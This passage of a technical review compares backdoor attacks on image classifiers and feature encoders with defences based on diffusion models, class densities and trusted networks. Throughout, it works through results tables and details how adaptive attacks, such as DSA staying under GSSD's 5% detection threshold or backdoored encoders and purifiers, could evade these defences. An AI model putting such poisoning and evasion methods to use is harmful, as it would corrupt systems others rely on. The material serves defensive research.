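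Their conclusions also vary in strength. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* began as a 2023 workshop paper, and the preprint's abstract warns that poisoning leads to wrong predictions when diffusion models serve as classifiers. The main text emphasises that diffusion classifiers are more robust than standard ones, while the appendix acknowledges that the attack still works on them. Pan and Yao's 2024 conference slides, *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, state simply that "Diffusion Classifier Is Robust". An ASR of 97% or more at two of the three poisoning rates contradicts this claim. It would be accurate to say that diffusion classifiers are less vulnerable at 1% poisoning.

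### Training on the generator's own pictures

Pan and colleagues had more success using a poisoned generator differently. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on poisoned photographs with captions such as "A photo of a garbage truck", used it to generate a new training set of the same size, and trained a classifier on that set.

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this defence cut the ASR of a patch attack from 87.1% to 0.7% at a poisoning rate of 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. At 5% poisoning, the patch attack's ASR was still 55.6%, while WaNet's was only 3.4%. On Caltech15, which has only 200 photographs per class, a Hello Kitty overlay still succeeded 47.7% of the time at 1% poisoning.

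The generated pictures suggest why the poisoning rate matters so much. At a 1% rate, when the prompt names the target class, most of the pictures with a trigger show that class. They are therefore correctly labelled, and Turner and colleagues found that adding triggers to correctly labelled images is a weak attack. At higher rates, more of the pictures with a trigger show other objects, so the generator reproduces the false labels. The experiment breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong content, but it doesn't restore any image's original label.

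It also gives a reason not to clean images with a generator trained on the poisoned set. When 10% of ImageNette was poisoned, 73% of the images generated for the target class contained the trigger, compared with just under half of the training images with that label.

### Evidence from accidental shortcuts

More of the evidence concerns shortcuts that nobody planted. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) observe in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut fits most of the training data. A generative classifier can't stop there because it has to model the whole input. The researchers also suspect that generative classifiers prefer the features that agree with the label most consistently.

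They trained diffusion classifiers on four image benchmarks and a generative language model on a benchmark of online comments. The table gives accuracy on the group of test examples where the shortcut is most misleading. For Camelyon17, it instead gives accuracy on slides from a hospital that is not in the training data.

| Benchmark | Likely shortcut | Ordinary training | Best method designed to correct shortcuts | Generative classifier |
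|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind the bird | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Gender, when judging hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | How a hospital stains its slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Region of a satellite image | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

All the models were trained from scratch, and none were tuned using knowledge of the shortcuts. The generative classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary test data for three of the five benchmarks, but on CivilComments their accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6%.

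Li and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was model size, because the diffusion network has 395 million parameters and the smallest network it was compared with has 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. Another was that learning to generate text produces better features. To test this on CivilComments, they trained one network to predict both the text and the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.7% for predicting the label alone. The same architecture reached 61.4% when it modelled the text given the label.

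The third test supported their own explanation. They measured how much individual comments still changed the network during training. In the discriminative model, this effect soon vanished for comments that the shortcut already explained, but in the generative model it persisted, so the network kept learning from the rest of the text in those comments.

### When the advantage disappears

To find the limits of the effect, Li and colleagues simulated two classes with one reliable "core" feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class. Discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

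We can reproduce this preference by hand. With unlimited data, discriminant analysis weights each feature by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class. The core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its weight is $2/0.15^2 = 89$. A shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1 has class averages of +0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is $1.6/0.36 = 4.4$, about a twentieth of the core feature's.

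If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. When the two disagree, the shortcut then determines the prediction about 37% of the time. In the simulation, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression at this setting, both on ordinary data and on examples where the shortcut is misleading. Discriminative classifiers also did better when the noise features varied little, because they had less noise to overfit.

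### Why a planted trigger is different

These results don't carry over well to backdoors. In the benchmarks, the content always agrees with the label and the shortcut sometimes doesn't, so a classifier that prefers the more consistent feature relies on the content. In a poisoned-label attack, the trigger is the more consistent feature. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, every image with the square is labelled "airplane", but only 89% of the trucks are labelled "truck", so the same preference should make the classifier rely on the square.

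Accidental shortcuts also have counterexamples in the training data. CelebA's training set contains a few blond men, so a model of blond people learns that men are rare among them but possible. In the simulation, the shortcut can favour the wrong class by at most 9 to 1. After a BadNets attack, the training data contain no correctly labelled trucks with a square, so the square can favour "airplane" by a far larger factor.

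WaNet and the two adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues leave some triggered images with their true labels, which makes these attacks more like accidental shortcuts. A diffusion classifier might do better against them than against BadNets, but Pan and colleagues tested only the square trigger.

Part of the explanation probably carries over. A generative classifier keeps learning about the whole image, so it should still represent many features of trucks after it has learned the trigger. This fits the filter's success, since removing a few errors would help little if the rest of the image carried no evidence of the true label.

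Older work on adversarial examples has the same limitation. An adversarial example is an image altered at test time to fool a classifier trained on clean data. Li and colleagues cite several papers from 2020 onwards in which deep generative classifiers, including diffusion classifiers, resisted such attacks better. The attacker in those papers has to find a small change that makes the image more likely under a wrong class than under the true one, whereas a backdoor attacker puts such images in the training set and the model learns them. Li and colleagues add that resistance to adversarial examples hasn't made classifiers resistant to ordinary changes in the data either.

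### Finding and repainting the trigger

The second use, purification, suits a defender who can access a trained model, perhaps through an online service, but not its training data.

In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) try to recover the true label of every test image using only the suspect model's predicted labels. Their method, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of pictures, in place of a diffusion model. The autoencoder divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and can produce a plausible picture even when 75% of them are hidden.

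Suppose the image is a truck with a square in the corner and the classifier predicts "airplane". The defence proceeds as follows:

1. It hides a random 75% of the patches, fills them in, and asks the classifier for a label. It does this 25 times.
2. It gives each patch two scores. One measures how different the patch looks after restoration, since the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw the square. The other is the share of the 25 trials in which the patch was hidden and the label changed.
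3. It refines each score in ten rounds. Each round hides half of the most suspicious patches, preferring patches next to each other. If the label changes, their scores go up and those of the other half go down. If it doesn't, the reverse happens.
4. It averages the two scores, repaints the patches that exceed a threshold, and blends the results for five thresholds into one image. The classifier labels that image.

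The refinement is necessary because the first label scores barely separate the trigger from the rest of the image. Suppose the trigger fits in one patch and the label changes exactly when that patch is hidden. The trigger patch then has an expected score of 0.75. Any other patch is hidden together with the trigger in about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the trials, so it scores about 0.56 even though it is unrelated to the backdoor.

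Sun and colleagues tested small white or coloured patches as triggers, and also 15 × 15 icons on larger photographs. The results below are for the larger of their two autoencoders, averaged over these triggers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
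| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

BDMAE recovers the true labels of triggered images very well on the two sets of small images. On ImageNet, it lowers clean accuracy by up to 13 points, so the claim that it works "without compromising clean images" is wrong there. The loss is just as large when the classifier has no backdoor.

With 50 or 100 classes, triggered images even do better than clean ones. A likely reason is that the search always looks for patches whose removal changes the label. In a triggered image these patches contain the trigger, but in a clean image they may contain, for example, a dog's face, and repainting that destroys the evidence for the true label.

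The method was less accurate against triggers made of random coloured curves that differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 80% to 82% of the labels and left an ASR of 10% to 13%. Sun and colleagues designed it for local triggers, and acknowledge that a trigger covering the whole image would need another step first. (The attack they call Blended is a patch of faint noise in one corner, so it doesn't test this.)

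### Redrawing the whole image

An overlay or a warp affects the whole image, so the defender has to regenerate all of it. It is difficult to do this in a way that destroys the trigger but preserves what the classifier needs. Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds some noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Even against their local triggers, this left an ASR of about 16% on CIFAR-10. It also altered the fine details that distinguish one face from another.

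*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator more guidance. A public image-tagging model first describes the picture with a list of words and a set of numerical features. The defence then blurs the picture to damage any trigger. Finally, Stable Diffusion redraws it, using the blurred version for the layout and the description for the content. The defence treats every image this way because it does not detect which ones carry a trigger.

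Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with BDMAE and with two other diffusion-based defences, ZIP and SampDetox. ZIP also blurs and redraws the image, but without using a description. SampDetox adds noise, using more where it detects a possible trigger, and then removes it. The table shows recovery accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Trigger | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
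| 2 × 2 patch | 86.2% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| Noise overlay | 30.1% | 58.1% | 69.2% | 82.8% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 2.8% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 83.2% |
| WaNet | 32.6% | 55.8% | 74.3% | 82.1% |

BDMAE matches SemPurify on the patch trigger but fails on the others. The Hello Kitty overlay had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.0% under BDMAE. SemPurify recovers the true label about equally well regardless of trigger type, and it kept the ASR below 2.5% on this dataset.

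The recovery figures aren't all calculated the same way. With no defence, the patch attack has an ASR of 100% but a recovery accuracy of 10%, so the recovery accuracy must include images from the target class. BDMAE's 2.8% can't include them, since a classifier that assigns nearly every image to the target class would get almost all of those images right. The comparison therefore slightly disadvantages some rivals. SemPurify's average recovery on CIFAR-10 is 85.0%, and leaving out the target class could lower that by less than two points.

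SemPurify lowered average clean accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.3 points on Imagenette and 7.3 points on traffic signs. The worst case was WaNet on traffic signs, where clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.6% and recovery was 77.5%. Reading a speed limit depends on one or two small digits, which a generator can easily lose when it redraws a blurred 32 × 32 image. The recovery accuracy for WaNet on Imagenette is uncertain, because the paper reports 82.3% in its main comparison and 76.9% in its ablation.

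The tagging model deserves more attention than Yu and colleagues give it. In their illustration, a backdoored classifier labels a triggered photograph of a church as a dog, but the tagger includes "church" in its list for the same photograph. A defender with such a tagger already has the correct label and so has little need to redraw the image.

The method relies more on the numerical features than on the tags. Against the patch on Imagenette, recovery was 83.4% with the features alone, 69.2% with the tags alone and 83.2% with both. The tags helped mainly against overlays with recognisable content, where they raised recovery from 72.6% to 77.7%. The features come from the same trusted network, so a small classifier trained on them would be a natural baseline if the defender has some correctly labelled images.

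### Testing one object at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which also repairs images locally. It divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a public network that outlines the objects and parts in a picture, instead of using a fixed grid. TRIM erases one region at a time, fills the hole, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It then repaints all the regions that changed the answer and classifies the result. It fills holes in small images by spreading in the surrounding colours, and uses Stable Diffusion for larger images.

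Erasing the truck would change the prediction too, so TRIM never tests regions that cover more than a quarter of the image. It also stores the features of regions it has already tested and reuses the result when a similar region appears in a later image.

TRIM reduced the average ASR over five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On a ten-class ImageNet set, ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the five ImageNet attacks had an ASR of only 10.5% before any defence, so it was a weak test. TRIM also worked against all-to-all attacks, leaving an average ASR of 4.6% on CIFAR-10, which makes sense because the method doesn't require knowledge of the target class.

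Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count a repair as successful when the classifier returns the true class, but they report this measure only in a graph for four attacks, so most of their evidence is about ASR. They didn't test warping triggers. Their main comparison lists Blended among attacks with 3 × 3 triggers, so it provides little evidence about overlays that cover the whole image. Triggers generated separately for each image were the hardest to defend against, with a remaining ASR of 16.3%.

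TRIM can also miss both triggers in an image if either alone is enough to produce the target class, because erasing just one doesn't change the predicted class. In the paper's test with two triggers, the ASR still fell to 3.5%, perhaps because one trigger was much stronger than the other.

TRIM is sensitive to its settings in the paper's own tests, although the paper describes it as robust across a wide range of them. On part of the ImageNet set, with a 24 × 24 patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was 78.5% when the limit on region size was 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50. ASR also rose, from 3.6% to 12.1%. A looser limit lets TRIM erase the main object. Clean accuracy also fell to 24.9% when the memory treated less similar regions as the same, presumably because TRIM then matched harmless regions to a trigger and judged them the same way. A defender without clean images has no obvious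 way to notice that a setting is wrong.

### Choosing between the two uses

A diffusion classifier trained from scratch needs no outside model, but it learns from the attacker's labels, and Pan and colleagues found that it usually learns the backdoor too. Purification keeps the backdoored classifier and relies on a generator that was not trained on the poisoned data. SemPurify also needs a trusted tagger, and TRIM needs a trusted segmentation model.

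A defender who trusts a public generator could use it as the classifier and discard the suspect model. This is sensible for classes such as trucks and frogs, which a public model has already learned. It wouldn't work for the 170 people in the face dataset that Sun and colleagues used, because only the suspect classifier has learned to tell them apart. BDMAE recovered about 92% of the labels on that dataset, since it leaves most of each face untouched. Purification is most useful in such cases, where the generator has learned what images look like in general but only the classifier was trained on the particular classes.

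The amount of computation also grows differently, because a diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise sample. With 100 noise samples, that is 1,000 runs per image for ten classes and 100,000 for a thousand. Li, Kumar and Pathak call the current amount of computation "impractically high", and training takes a further two to three days on one graphics processor.

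The amount of computation purification needs doesn't depend on the number of classes. BDMAE needs about 50 restorations and nearly as many queries to the classifier. In Yu and colleagues' timings on Imagenette, BDMAE took 0.2 seconds per image, SemPurify 0.5 seconds and SampDetox 12 seconds. TRIM, tested on its own ImageNet set, took about seven seconds per image with Stable Diffusion. Its memory reduces this time, and after 1,000 images only 28% of regions needed repainting. These times are acceptable for checking uploaded photographs, but even half a second is slow for a car reading road signs.

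The approaches also fail against different triggers. An ordinary patch defeats a diffusion classifier if the attacker poisons 5% of the data, and the filter only partly fixes this. BDMAE handles patches well but fails against overlays and warps. TRIM should have the same weakness because it can repaint only separate regions of limited size. SemPurify handled patches, overlays and warps in the settings its developers tested.

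SemPurify could have more trouble with a trigger that is a meaningful object. If the attacker pastes a small, realistic airplane into the sky above a truck, the tagger will probably list an airplane, and that tag will then guide the generator to preserve it. The Hello Kitty overlay was only a mild version of this problem because it was faint and didn't depict any of the classes.

All of these repairs also assume that the diffusion model is clean. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) investigates attacks that plant a backdoor in the defensive diffusion model.

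## Attacks aimed at the features and the density model

Recovering a label from class densities depends on three assumptions. The trigger must barely change the features, relabelled images must be a minority among the images they resemble, and any third-party model the defender uses must be free of backdoors. An attacker who knows the defence can design an adaptive attack, one built to violate one of these assumptions.

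### Pulling triggered images towards the target class

The most direct attack uses a trigger that makes a truck's features look like an airplane's. If it works, the features are no longer insensitive to the trigger, and the attacker's label is the more likely one under the density model.

Sabolić and colleagues tested GSSD this way on CIFAR-10. They assumed the attacker has the clean dataset and knows how the defender trains the SimCLR network. The attacker trains a similar network as a stand-in, then searches for an overlay that brings the features of triggered images as close as possible to the average for real airplanes. With 10% of the training set poisoned and no defence, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.7%. GSSD reduced the ASR to 0.27% and clean accuracy to 93.6%.

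GSSD classified the poisoning as disruptive and filtered out every poisoned image. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a stronger trigger can bring images closer to the target class but also makes them more similar to each other, and so more likely to stand out as a group.

Another possible explanation is that SimCLR learns to recognise the overlay. The stand-in network trained only on clean images, but the defender's network trains on the poisoned set, where a tenth of the images share the overlay. Learning to recognise it would move those images' features somewhere the attacker didn't intend.

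GSSD judged this attack disruptive, but we can't tell from that where the images ended up in feature space, because GSSD checks only an image's density under labels other than its own. That density is low both for an image far from every class and for one deep inside the airplane class. Sabolić and colleagues suggest recovering original labels when the poisoning is non-disruptive, which was not GSSD's judgement here. The test shows that the defence blocked the attack, but the paper doesn't report recovery accuracy, so we don't know how many true labels it recovered.

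In their later paper, Sabolić and colleagues tried a similar attack on VIBE, aimed at its All4One features. Without a defence, the ASR was 99.2%. With VIBE, it was 0.6% according to the main text and 0.8% according to the appendix. Clean accuracy with VIBE was about 94.5%, higher than the undefended network's 91.2%.

They add that VIBE returned the poisoned images to their actual classes, though they give no figure. If so, the trigger probably failed to give trucks airplane-like features in the network that VIBE trained. If it had succeeded, the quota would still have forced VIBE to move about 5,000 images out of the airplane class, but VIBE would have had little basis for choosing the poisoned ones.

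### How far to trust these tests

The two results are consistent with the suggested trade-off. The overlay in the GSSD test could change a pixel value by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the defence detected it. The VIBE test limited the trigger pattern to 32, and the labels apparently remained recoverable. But the two tests used different features and defences. To test the trade-off properly, researchers would have to vary the trigger's strength against a single defence and measure how far the images move.

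An attacker may also be able to avoid the trade-off with a small shift in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Such a shift is enough to mislead an exact density model, but it is unclear whether GSSD's small flows would learn it. The easiest way to evade GSSD may be to poison fewer images, since it missed an ordinary BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

Developers who test their own defence can show that a particular well-informed attack fails, but not that no better attack exists. They have less reason than an attacker to keep improving an attack that fails. A low ASR may also mean that the attack was weak. Neither paper reports how close the triggered images came to the target class in the defender's own network, so we can't tell whether the defence worked despite a successful shift in the features or whether the attack never produced one.

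Both attacks also aimed at the average features of the target class rather than at the defence's decision rule. A harder test would optimise the trigger jointly against GSSD's density ratios and its check for disruptive poisoning, or against VIBE's pseudolabels. The test would be even more convincing if an independent team ran it and reported recovery accuracy.

### When self-supervised training learns the trigger

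CTRL, the attack from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, targets the training that produces the features. It adds a trigger to images of the target class, such as airplanes, and hides it in the frequency spectrum, where the trigger survives SimCLR's cropping and recolouring. The network can then match two versions of a photograph by their trigger, and it learns to associate the trigger with the features of airplanes. At test time, a truck image with the trigger gets features similar to those of airplanes.

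This attack breaks the assumption that the features do not respond to the trigger. Like other clean-label attacks, it also leaves VIBE no false labels to correct.

Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE against CTRL on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR because CTRL was designed for that kind of training. They repeated the test with MIMIC, which removes backdoors from a trained feature network. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR.

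| Classifier | SimCLR features | SimCLR features with MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no defence | 81.0% / 64.3% | 61.9% / 7.7% |
| DBD | 51.4% / 30.6% | 49.8% / 0.0% |
| VIBE | 84.5% / 26.8% | 71.6% / 4.2% |

VIBE did better than DBD overall, but with standard features it still assigned the target class to more than a quarter of triggered images. Its recovery accuracy in that setting therefore can't exceed 73.2%. The paper's caption claim that VIBE "defends against the attacks on self-supervision" overstates this result.

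MIMIC accounts for much of the improvement in the last column, since it reduced the ASR to 7.7% even for plain logistic regression. But it lowered VIBE's clean accuracy by 13 points. Sabolić and colleagues rank the methods by clean accuracy minus ASR, and VIBE with MIMIC scores highest at 67.4. That score gives equal weight to a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy. If triggered images are rare, a user would get more correct answers from VIBE without MIMIC.

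This version of CTRL worked when the researchers stored pixel values as 32-bit decimals, but not when they stored them as ordinary 8-bit whole numbers. Most image files use 8-bit values, so the attack might not survive being saved and shared. The researchers couldn't reproduce another attack on self-supervised training.

These difficulties don't show that such attacks are impractical in general. *DEFUSE* reports an ASR of 63.6% for a CTRL attack on a CLIP network, and 87.2% for BLTO, which optimises its trigger, on a ResNet-18.

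### Becoming the majority in an empty region

An attacker who poisons 1% of a dataset can still supply nearly all the images in some small part of it. The density-aware sample-specific attack (DSA), which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses this to break the assumption that relabelled images are a minority among the images they resemble.

Let $r(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ be the density of clean images at $x$ divided by the density of triggered ones, and let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate. For an image that a clean classifier would never assign to the target class $t$, an ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data gives that class the probability

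$$P(t\mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,r(x)}.$$

With 1% poisoning, this exceeds 50% only where triggered images are more than 99 times as dense as clean ones, which is equivalent to the break-even ratio.

Wang and colleagues then write down the attacker's two aims. One is to raise the target class's probability on clean images as little as possible:

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{1-P_{\text{clean}}(t\mid x)}{1+\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,r(x)}\right].$$

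The other is to make triggered images miss the target class as rarely as possible:

$$L_2 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{1-P_{\text{clean}}(t\mid x)}{1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,r(x)}}\right].$$

Both quantities shrink when clean and triggered images barely overlap, so in theory the attacker can keep the model accurate and also make the backdoor reliable. DSA trains a network to produce a different faint trigger for each image, changing no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. It uses estimates of $r(x)$ to steer the triggered images towards sparse regions.

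Such a backdoor should be hard to remove by fine-tuning on clean images, because those images give little information about a region that contains none of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with FST, a fine-tuning defence, using a clean set 2% as large as the training set. The table gives the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%, with the most persistent of six other attacks for comparison.

| Dataset | DSA, no defence | DSA after FST | Best other attack after FST |
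|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 79.4% | 8.6% |
| Traffic signs | 99.5% | 40.2% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.9% | 43.3% | 3.1% |

The paper reports that DSA leads by 50 to 85 percentage points, but across all datasets and poisoning rates the lead ranges from about 30 to almost 100. DSA wasn't always the most persistent attack under other forms of fine-tuning. On traffic signs with 5% poisoning, sample-specific ISSBA triggers kept an ASR of 90.1% after FE-tuning, compared with 74.8% for DSA. A defence that prunes backdoor neurons found none or almost none in the DSA model.

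SampDetox, which adds noise to images and removes it with a diffusion model, did much better. It reduced DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%, though that was still more than twice the ASR of any other attack. Cleaning the image makes sense against a faint trigger, wherever the trigger is in the data. The experiment didn't measure recovery accuracy, which could be at most 83%.

The theory may not fully explain why DSA persists. $L_2$ also falls if a clean classifier already assigns the triggered image to the target class, and DSA adds a third objective that encourages this. Some of the triggers may therefore work as adversarial examples, which fool even a model with no backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images probably wouldn't fix that. On traffic signs, DSA survived FST better with 0.5% of the data poisoned (71.3%) than with 5% (52.2%), which would be odd if the attack relied only on the planted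 association. Testing the triggers on a classifier trained only on clean data would separate the two effects.

### Would the density-aware attack defeat GSSD or VIBE?

Wang and colleagues did not test DSA on GSSD, VIBE or any other defence that models each class's density, and their theory does not settle whether it would defeat them. In a region without clean images, only the attacker's label, airplane, has any density, so Bayes' rule returns that label. But GSSD's check for disruptive poisoning is designed to detect a large group of images that fits no other class, so it might detect this attack.

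The attacker could stay below that check's threshold, which is 5% by default in GSSD. If DSA poisons 0.5% of CIFAR-10 at random, it alters 250 images, about 25 of which are already airplanes. The airplane label then holds about 5,225 images, 4.8% of them triggered, so the check would miss the attack even if it flagged every triggered image as an outlier. DSA's ASR at this poisoning rate was still 97.8% without a defence. At 1% poisoning, the triggered share would be about 9%, enough for GSSD to detect the attack.

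It is also uncertain whether DSA's images would be outliers for GSSD. Wang and colleagues write about the model's feature space, but their method estimates the density ratio on the images themselves. A change of at most 4 out of 255 may have little effect on self-supervised features, in which case a triggered truck would stay among the trucks and GSSD could recover its label. An attack that estimated the densities in self-supervised features would test these defences more directly.

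VIBE's class quota would help little at 0.5% poisoning, because it would have to move only about 225 surplus images out of the airplane class. VIBE also removes an outlying group, which might catch the triggered images, but only if they ended up close together and far enough from the rest.

### Feature networks from someone else

A defender who runs GSSD on CLIP features, or VIBE on DINOv2 features, has to assume that the downloaded network is clean.

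A backdoored feature network (usually called a backdoored encoder in papers) gives normal features for ordinary images but maps triggered images close to a class the attacker chose. The attacker can poison the data the developer collects, or train the network and publish it. According to *DEFUSE*, poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data can be enough.

The downstream dataset may then be clean, with every truck labelled "truck", and the density models may describe each class correctly. A triggered truck at test time still gets the features of an airplane, so the density models return the wrong label. Relabelling the dataset does not help because its labels are already correct.

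An attacker who controls the network can also avoid the trade-off between strength and detectability. The BadEncoder attack trains the network to align triggered images with the target class. DRUPE adds a step that matches the distribution of triggered images to that of clean ones, so the triggered images don't form a conspicuous cluster.

### DEFUSE detects, but recovers few labels

*DEFUSE* checks whether a network's features still describe the image. It fine-tunes SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, to generate a picture from the suspect network's features alone. A trusted network, DINOv2, then compares that picture with the input. If the input shows a truck but the generated picture shows a banana, the defence flags the input.

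In the paper's tests against seven attacks, *DEFUSE* scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on area under the precision–recall curve, the highest or joint highest score against every attack. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if half the images carry a trigger.

Despite these scores, the defence can still raise many false alarms. Against SSL-Backdoor, a patch attack, it caught 85.2% of triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged carried a trigger. The weakest competing defences had a precision close to 50%, which suggests that half the test images were triggered. If so, the defence also flagged about one clean image in five. In a service where triggered inputs are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false.

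The paper also tests the method as a purifier, which adds some noise to the input and then uses the diffusion model to redraw it. The "before" column below gives results for the backdoored network without a defence.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Backdoor | 95.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.4% |

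The accuracies appear to be for triggered images. The same networks classify 60% to 63% of clean images correctly, so the purifier recovers less than half of that accuracy. For BadCLIP, it removes the attack completely but still mislabels most images. *DEFUSE* is therefore a detector that recovers labels poorly. A likely reason is that the features guiding the new picture come from the backdoored network.

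An attacker who knows the defence can add noise that makes the drawing resemble the input. In a test on 50 images, this reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding random noise to the images raised the AUROC to 0.90, but the attacker in that test didn't adjust the attack to the random noise, which a determined attacker would do.

### Repairing features by comparing networks

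*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) uses several trusted networks to repair the features of a suspect one. Large networks trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. If the suspect network places an image among airplanes while the others place it among trucks, someone may have tampered with the suspect network.

The method has a detector and a purifier. Chen and colleagues train the detector to tell whether features from the suspect and trusted networks come from the same image or from different ones. The purifier works like a diffusion model on features instead of pixels. It learns to remove noise from the suspect network's features using the trusted networks' features as a guide. At test time, it produces the features that the suspect network would normally give such an image, and the existing classifier labels the result.

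This defence recovers labels. Across seven attacks on image-only networks, it raised average accuracy on triggered ImageNet images from 0.6% to 66.5% and reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 3.4%. Clean accuracy was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. Across two attacks on image–text networks, it reached 54.8% on triggered images and 64.0% on clean ones, with an ASR of 0%. In both groups, accuracy was about 10 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones.

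Chen and colleagues also prove that the ideal detector's average score differs between matched and mismatched features by at least the amount of information the networks share. The proof pairs features from randomly chosen images, so it applies to a triggered image only to the extent that the image's features resemble those of an unrelated image. A trigger that turned one breed of dog into a similar breed would create a smaller mismatch.

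The results depend on the trusted networks. Chen and colleagues tested a version with four such networks (DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec) in which the attacker corrupts some of them.

| Corrupted networks | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
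| All four | 0.0% | 100% |

The purifier depends on some networks more than others. Corrupting DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec together left 34.3% accuracy and an ASR of 3.9%, and corrupting SigLIP2 alone did more damage. The paper's main experiments use only SigLIP2 and DINOv2, so a defender using that version relies heavily on SigLIP2 being clean. Using networks from different companies may not be enough, because networks trained on overlapping web data could learn the same planted trigger.

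A defender with a trusted DINOv2 could often discard the suspect network and use DINOv2's features directly. The Platonic Defense is more useful when replacing the suspect network would mean rebuilding everything that uses its features.

### Image generators from someone else

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the diffusion model that a defence uses to clean images, as Li, Pang and colleagues show in *Watch the Watcher!*. The model cleans ordinary inputs as usual, but its denoising steers inputs with the attacker's trigger towards images the attacker has chosen. In their case studies, classifiers that relied on such a model to clean adversarial examples became much less accurate, and certified robustness guarantees became weaker.

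Those studies concern adversarial examples, not the recovery of labels from a poisoned classifier. But SemPurify, and TRIM when it uses Stable Diffusion, would have the same weakness. A clean classifier could still give the wrong answer because the purifier has already replaced the truck with something else, and inspecting the classifier for a backdoor would find nothing.

*DEFUSE* also depends on a public generator. It reports that adding up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of the total, to the fine-tuning data hardly changed detection, and attributes this to what the generator had already learned about natural images. That explanation assumes the downloaded generator was clean, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a backdoor already inside it.
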